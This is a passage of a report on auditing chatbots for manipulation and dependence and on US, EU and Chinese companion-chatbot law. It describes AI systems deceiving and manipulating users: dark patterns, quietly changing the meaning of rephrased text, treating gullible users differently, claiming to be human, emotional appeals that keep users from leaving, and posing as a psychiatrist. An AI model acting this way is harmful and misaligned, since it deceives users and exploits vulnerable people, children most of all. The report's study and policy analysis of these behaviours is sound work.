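The part that outsiders can see is still worth testing. *SpecEval* (2025) describes the first systematic audit of models against their makers' own published specifications. One model writes test prompts for each statement in a specification, and the model being tested answers them. OpenAI released its own set of tests alongside the March 2026 essay. Both kinds of audit are based on the specification, so they may miss a tactic that the company never thought to prohibit.

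Other benchmarks test for harmful behaviour. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) contains 660 prompts designed to elicit six kinds of "dark pattern", or design that works against the user. These include user retention, which here means cultivating a false sense of friendship, and sneaking, in which a model changes the meaning of a text it was asked only to rephrase. Language models judged the replies and found dark patterns in 48% of them. Rates for individual models ranged from 30% to 61%, but all these models are now old.

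Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite (2025) built the *INTIMA* benchmark around the ways people describe companionship with chatbots. Its 368 prompts cover 31 behaviours, such as giving the chatbot a name or confiding in it. A judge decides whether each reply reinforces companionship, maintains a boundary or does neither. All the models tested, which are now old, reinforced companionship far more often than they maintained boundaries. *INTIMA* measures how a model responds to intimacy, and a high score for reinforcing companionship is not in itself harmful. A warm reply may be right for a housebound man, and a reminder that he is talking to software may only hurt him.

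A model that passes 300 representative prompts without a single failure could still have a true failure rate as high as 1%, at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, a user who gets 50 replies a day would encounter a failure every other day on average. Benchmark prompts are also rarely representative, because designers choose them to provoke a particular fault.

### Testing longer conversations

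A single reply will not reveal behaviour that depends on what happened last month. Testing for it requires a simulated user with a memory, a daily life and some weakness that an agent could exploit. The tester runs months of simulated conversations with two copies of this user, identical except for the weakness, and looks for differences in how the agent treats them. Williams and colleagues used short paired tests to show that their model treated gullible users differently.

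Researchers have only begun to build tests that cover longer periods. Tang and colleagues tabulate 13 studies and test sets. One, *When Not to Help*, compares three policies over a long simulated relationship. Another, *ProactiveEval*, simulates six conversational situations over several turns. Both examine when and how well an agent helps, but neither was built to detect manipulation. The results of *When Not to Help* apply only to its simplified model of a user.

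A simulated user becomes dependent on an agent only if the designer has written a rule for how dependence develops. Testing with simulated users can show that an agent exploits the weakness described in that rule, which is a good reason not to release the agent. But it can't show how many real people have that weakness, or whether they would recover from it on their own.

One study in Tang and colleagues' table followed 1,508 students through a semester of real classroom use, but their questions were anonymous, so nobody could trace what happened to any individual student. None of the 13 studies linked an agent's behaviour to people's long-term outcomes.

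### Why old logs are not enough

An operator already has records of millions of conversations, and may hope to use them to predict how a gentler agent would have done. The standard method weights each recorded result by how likely the new policy was to make the same choice:

estimated value = average of (new probability ÷ old probability) × result

Suppose the old agent decided at random, with equal chances, whether to send a message. If the new agent would always stay silent, each recorded silence counts double and each message counts for nothing. This works for one decision, but over twenty decisions, only about one user in a million will have been left alone every time, and that user's result would carry a weight of 2²⁰, or about a million. If the old agent always sent a message in some situation, the logs contain no information about the effect of staying silent in that situation.

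Tang and colleagues propose micro-randomised trials, in which the system randomly decides whether to intervene at each suitable moment. These trials can show whether a suggestion helps someone finish their work in the next hour. They are less useful for studying dependence, because the system messages every user at some moments and not at others, so researchers cannot isolate the effects of months of contact.

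### A long comparison as an audit

The missing test is a long randomised comparison, on a working product, between the operator's usual version and one not tuned for engagement. It would resemble the dependence study proposed earlier, but it would check a particular company's claim that its product serves its users, so someone outside the company would have to measure the results.

An auditor would first have to confirm that the comparison version was untuned. Even with return visits removed from the training reward, the version would still be tuned if the company had picked it from several candidates because people came back to it most. The same would be true if the company had chosen the notifications or the agent's instructions that way. The auditor would need to see the rewards and the records of past A/B tests, which outsiders currently lack.

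The auditor should also assign the users and collect outcome data outside the product. Surveys inside the app would miss people who had left, and an agent that had learned to please users might influence their answers. Besides measuring dependence, the auditor should fully explain to users how the agent was trained and then ask whether they approve of it.

An audit can need far fewer participants if it recruits only the users most likely to be harmed. Suppose that 5% of users are heavy users, that tuning raises dependence among them from 10% to 15%, and that no other users become dependent. Across all users, dependence rises only from 0.5% to 0.75%, and the auditor needs about 15,600 people in each group to detect the change. If the audit recruits only heavy users, it needs about 700 in each group. The auditor has to identify heavy users before the trial, because the two versions may themselves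 change who becomes one. If the participants have already used the tuned version, those given the untuned one will show the effect of withdrawing tuning, which could differ from the effect of never having been exposed to it.

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab have already worked together on such questions, in joint studies of emotional use of ChatGPT. A longer audit would have to cope with frequent updates to the product. If only the usual version were updated, the auditor would end up comparing a new model with an old one. The operator would have to apply each improvement to both versions, and pay to train and run a second model for as long as the audit lasted.

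## What the law restricts

A company has little reason to let outsiders inspect its training rewards unless a law requires it. So far, lawmakers have mostly regulated behaviour that is easier to see, such as whether a chatbot tells users it is a machine, what it says about suicide and whether it flatters children. The strictest rules protect only users under 18.

### Telling users they are talking to a machine

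California's governor signed SB 243 on 13 October 2025. The final text, the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. The definition excludes bots used only for customer service or similar work, and some video game characters and smart speakers. According to the California Legislature's *SB 243 (Padilla and Becker)* (2025), trade groups objected that the definition still covered general assistants, and asked whether a model sustains a relationship if it can draw on earlier conversations.

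If a reasonable person would mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must state clearly that it is artificial. When the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must always disclose that the chatbot is artificial and, by default, remind the user at least every three hours to take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

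New York has had its own companion law since 5 November 2025. According to Rijo, it covers systems that remember users between sessions, ask unprompted questions about their emotions, and keep up a dialogue about personal matters. During long conversations, operators must remind users of every age that they are not talking to a human.

SB 1119, which California's governor signed on 10 September 2026, deletes SB 243's special duties toward minors and adds broader ones that start on 1 July 2027. New California laws normally take effect on 1 January, and the full text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) sets no later date for the deletion. Operators therefore appear to have no duty under either law to give children the three-hour reminder in the first half of 2027.

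A chatbot can also contradict the notice. In *The Ticker Tape*, the legal scholar Andelka Phillips describes asking several companions in November 2026 whether they were human. Characters on Character.AI, Nastia and Kindroid said they were, while the assistant Pi said it was an AI. SB 243 regulates the operator's notice, so a clear banner might satisfy it even when the character claims to be human. The newer California and New York laws cover the character's claim, but only when the user is a child.

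### Suicide and other dangerous content

SB 243 bars operators from running a companion chatbot without a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The protocol, which covers adults too, must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. From July 2027, operators must report the number of referrals each year. They must also measure suicidal thinking using "evidence-based methods", a term that the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* criticises as undefined.

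Under SB 1119, an operator that believes a child is in immediate danger of suicide or self-harm must also notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's, or give the child a direct route to a crisis line. New York's new law, S9051B, bans responses to minors that promote or facilitate suicide, self-harm, disordered eating or drug abuse.

These rules are easier to enforce than rules about dependence, because a single transcript can show that an operator broke them.

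### Designs that hold users

An earlier draft of SB 243 went further, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 243 (Padilla)* (2025). It would have made operators take reasonable steps to stop companions from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or "encouraging increased engagement, usage, or response rates". Californian paediatricians supported this, arguing that unpredictable rewards can lead to compulsive use. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that the ban would restrict speech to every user, including adults, and that it was unclear whether chatbot addiction was serious enough to justify this.

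Legislators dropped the ban, which was no longer among the bill's main provisions by 4 September 2025, and the final law contains nothing like it. According to the California Legislature, late amendments also replaced outside audits with self-reporting, and the bill lost some of its supporters.

SB 1119 restores part of the idea for children. From July 2027, an operator that admits children must set its companion chatbots to:

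- keep no memory of past conversations for use in later ones, apart from information needed for purposes such as safety
- send no push notifications
- stop after one hour in a single session and two hours in a day.

Only a parent can change these settings. The operator must also take reasonable measures to prevent the chatbot from discouraging breaks, suggesting that a child needs to return often, encouraging a child to rely on it for emotional support, or praising a child out of proportion to the context. Prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one.

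Operators must have an outside audit by 2029 and every two years after that, but companies with annual revenue below $500 million are exempt until 2032. Rijo reports that consumers had spent a total of $221 million on companion apps by July 2025, so the exemption probably covers nearly every company that makes only companions.

New York's S9051B takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 28 October 2026, during her re-election campaign, as Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, reports. The text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), covers any generative AI system that gives ongoing, adaptive responses in ordinary language, which includes general assistants. It lists twelve "unsafe" features that operators may not provide to minors. A chatbot may not, for example:

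- suggest that it is human or has human emotions
- imply that it has a personal or professional relationship with the user
- flatter the user, or make emotional appeals
- ask unprompted questions about the user's emotions
- use personal information that the user gave it more than twelve hours earlier or in a previous session.

The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 for each violation. A court can also order the company to destroy unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it.

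One of the twelve features concerns engagement directly, but it covers only responses that "optimize user engagement" in a way that overrides the chatbot's safety guardrails. An operator could reward return visits in training without breaching this clause, as long as the guardrails still worked.

Operators must withhold all twelve features until they have established that a user is an adult, and the user's word is not enough. An adult who has not passed an age check will therefore get the children's version. The law also defines a protected minor as someone the operator actually knows to be under 18, which is hard to reconcile with a duty to check everyone. The Business Council's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* called an earlier draft self-contradictory for this reason.

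The European Commission proposed a similar law, the KIDS Act, on 17 September 2026. *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* (Roeingh, 2026) reports that it would apply to AI companions and general chatbots that minors can use. Article 14 would require providers to avoid features that simulate relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". By default, chatbots could not reuse information from a minor's earlier conversations unless safety required it. Providers would have to assess the risks before launch, and all but the smallest would have to keep monitoring them afterwards. *EU proposes Kids Act banning social media for under-13s* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports fines of up to 6%. The European Parliament and the member states have not yet agreed to any of these measures.

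China's internet regulator published draft rules on human-like AI in December 2025 that would protect adults as well. The draft would bar providers from designing their services with the goal of making users dependent or replacing human company. It would also require a reminder after two hours of continuous use, and emotional companions would have to let users leave when they asked to. The rule about leaving is easy to test, but the ban would be hard to enforce against a company that never wrote the goal down.

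### Manipulation as such

The EU's general AI law, the AI Act, restricts manipulation of people of any age. Article 5 has applied since February 2025. It bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques if three further conditions hold:

1. The technique has the aim or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
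2. It leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made.
3. The decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

A second ban covers systems that exploit a weakness due to age, disability, or social or economic situation, again if significant harm is likely. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The words "or the effect" partly settle the dispute about intention described earlier. A regulator does not have to prove that the company wanted to distort anyone's behaviour, but may still have to show that the technique was purposefully manipulative or deceptive. It is therefore hard to say whether the law covers a guilt trip that a model learned in training without its developers' knowledge.

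The requirement of significant harm excludes most everyday manipulation. A companion that keeps an adult talking for another minute would not meet it, and one that does so repeatedly over months would meet it only if someone could prove the cumulative harm. Negreiro and Anaç (2026) observe that the EU has no legal framework specific to companions, although the AI Act, the Digital Services Act and data protection law may each apply.

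### Four test cases

The table applies the three children's measures to a 15-year-old. The California column assumes that the system counts as a companion chatbot.

| What the system does | California SB 1119 | New York S9051B | Proposed KIDS Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| A general assistant brings up something she confided yesterday | Not by default, unless her safety requires it | Banned | Not by default, unless her safety requires it |
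| A maths tutor praises her | Allowed if the praise is proportionate | Unclear, because the law does not define flattery | Probably allowed |
| A companion asks one more question when she says goodbye | Restricted if it discourages her from taking a break | Restricted if it appeals to her emotions or asks about them | Restricted if the design is likely to create dependence |
| A shopping agent recommends a sponsor's product | Exempt if it only does customer service; otherwise the advertisement needs a label | Exempt if it can discuss nothing else | Probably allowed |

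New York's rule has no exception for safety. *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (Brinsa, 2026) repeats an example from the Future of Privacy Forum, in which a child mentions a peanut allergy and asks the next day about a candy bar that contains peanuts. The law may bar the chatbot from using the earlier conversation to warn her. It would be worse if the chatbot could not use a conversation about suicide from the night before. California and the Commission both avoid this by letting the system use information when safety requires it.

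If a tutoring system says "I'm proud of you for telling me that", another of the Forum's examples, the remark could be encouragement or prohibited flattery. New York also bans any suggestion of a professional relationship or a role as an authority figure, so a system that calls itself "your tutor" may already be at risk of breaking the law. A program limited to maths might be exempt as research or technical assistance, but a general assistant that helps with homework would not. Brinsa notes that the New York law applies to behaviour "at any point" in an interaction, so a single sentence might be enough to violate it. California's law requires only reasonable measures.

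In De Freitas and colleagues' experiments, hinting that there was more to say kept people talking longest, and the two American laws cover this tactic least clearly. New York's law covers "You're leaving me already?" because it is an emotional appeal, but "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" contains no emotion and does not tell the child to stay. The Chinese draft fits this tactic better because it concerns whether the user can leave, whatever words the companion uses.

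These laws mostly leave the sponsored shopping agent to ordinary consumer protection law, which bans deceptive selling. SB 1119 bars operators from using personal information from a child's chats to target advertisements, but it allows labelled advertisements based on an interest the child expresses in the same session. Labels had little effect in the book experiment. A friendly manner can bring a sales agent closer to the companion rules. Crowell & Moring's *New Calif. Chatbot Bill May Make AI Assistants Into Liabilities* warned that SB 243 might cover a charming hotel concierge chatbot that tries to keep guests talking and sell them longer stays.

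Almost none of these restrictions apply when the user is an adult who has passed an age check. An assistant can remember them, a tutor can flatter them and a companion can beg them to stay, unless the behaviour breaks consumer law or, in the EU, causes enough harm to breach Article 5 of the AI Act.

The cases also show that the label "companion" does little to identify which chatbots a law should cover. Britain plans to bar under-18s from "romantic companion" chatbots, but McStay (2026) argues in *Intimate Functionality* that teenagers mostly confide in ChatGPT. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) likewise concludes that policy cannot meaningfully separate companions from other chatbots.

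### Lawsuits and investigations

The best-known case concerned Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida who died by suicide in February 2024. A lawsuit against Character.AI alleged that he had become isolated during months of sexualised conversations with one of its characters. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of the claims go ahead, and declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. Character.AI and Google settled this and several other cases in January 2026, AlgeriaTech reports, so no court decided whether the chatbot contributed to his death.

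States have sued Character.AI too. Kentucky's attorney general alleges that the company subjected children to an "uncontrolled experiment", and Pennsylvania's State Board of Medicine sued in May 2026 over a character that allegedly posed as a licensed psychiatrist. The company filed for bankruptcy protection in October 2026, with several suits still open. Its technology may outlast it. Disney has started the bidding for a licence to the technology at $20 million and is hiring much of the company's staff, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026).

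Eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026. Levy reports that they accuse the company of breaking consumer protection laws by hurting children and deceiving adults. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for younger users. California filed its own suit on 16 November, and Phillips writes that it makes an allegation similar to Kentucky's. No court has yet tested these accusations.

The Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer protection agency, began an inquiry into companion chatbots in September 2025. It ordered seven companies, including Meta, OpenAI and the owner of Character.AI, to explain how they test for harm to children and how they make money from engagement. Such an order can force a company to provide information that outside researchers cannot get, but it is not an accusation of wrongdoing.

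### A duty of care, or narrower rules?

A list of banned behaviours cannot cover every tactic a model might learn. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants Congress to impose a duty of care instead. Chatbot companies would have to take precautions against reasonably foreseeable harm to minors, test for it and publish the results. The group argues that companies can quietly abandon voluntary commitments, and that teenagers may move to chatbots with fewer safeguards if only the large companies behave well. It also cites leaked documents in which Meta said the aim of training chatbots to message users first was to improve "re-engagement and user retention".

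California nearly adopted such a duty. According to earlier summaries of SB 1119 reproduced by CalMatters (2026), the bill required operators to ensure that a companion posed no "unreasonable risk" of certain harms to minors. The final version drops that general duty and punitive damages for injured children, but keeps the specific requirements.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, thinks legislators are already doing too much. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, accepts that recent suicides show a need for regulation, but opposes age checks for all users, bans for minors, legal time limits and what the report calls the "addiction" narrative. Ambrose proposes instead that parents mark a child's device with a flag that apps must check, so adults would not have to prove their age. Ambrose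 also favours better parental controls, more research, and specific rules for conversations about suicide.

The objection to age checks applies strongly to New York's law, which requires adults to prove their age to use an ordinary chatbot. The law limits the damage by requiring companies to delete the information immediately and to offer at least one method that needs no government identity document or keeps the user anonymous. California's approach is closer to Ambrose's, because operators can rely on an age signal from the device or app store. A flag that parents must switch on would miss children whose parents never do so, and those may be the least supervised children.

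Ambrose also warns of a patchwork of state laws, with nearly 100 chatbot bills before state legislatures by August 2026. For example, a parent in California can turn on a chatbot's memory, but a parent in New York cannot consent to the use of what a child confided in earlier conversations. A company can obey both laws by giving every American child the New York version, but then the strictest state's law determines what children elsewhere get, and they lose the allergy warning too.

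*CCIA Comments on NY S 9051 A 10379* (Sepe, 2026), written for a technology trade association, argues that S9051B's subjective definitions would discourage useful AI for young people, and that the law should cover only children under 13. A duty of care would be even vaguer. A company might not learn what "reasonable" meant until a court ruled against it, although it could defend itself by showing that it had tested its design and acted on the results. S9051B does not take such efforts into account.

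### Proving that a design causes dependence

Applying Article 14 of the KIDS Act would require judging whether a design is "likely" to create emotional dependence. Roeingh points out that the line between attachment and dependence is unclear, that the same design may affect a 10-year-old and a 17-year-old differently, and that each message may look harmless on its own. Article 14 also does not expressly mention training, although training may produce the clingy behaviour.

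A provider would have to predict the effect before launch, but the trials described earlier did not settle whether attachment becomes dependence. The two largest trials recruited adults, and the Virginia report describes the scientific evidence on minors as limited.

Individual lawsuits face a further difficulty. In an American civil case, the injured person must usually show that the defendant more likely than not caused the harm. Take the figures from the study proposed earlier, in which 3% of users become dependent on an ordinary companion and 5% on one tuned for engagement. If nothing else distinguishes the users, the chance that tuning caused a particular person's dependence is:

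(5 − 3) / 5 = 40%

Each dependent user would lose on these figures, even though tuning had made 20,000 extra people dependent for every million users. The chance would reach 50% only if a design at least doubled the rate of dependence. A claimant could still win with evidence about her own case, such as chat logs in which the companion repeatedly talked her out of leaving.

A regulator could act on a difference between users of the tuned and untuned versions without working out which users the tuning harmed. It would still need the data to compare them, which the company holds. SB 1119's auditors can see any documents they reasonably need, but their task is to check whether the operator has met the law's requirements, which do not include measuring dependence.

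New York and California restrict a list of behaviours, whether or not anyone can show that they cause dependence. This makes violations easier to identify, but it also bans some harmless expressions of warmth and leaves operators free to use tactics that aren't on the list.
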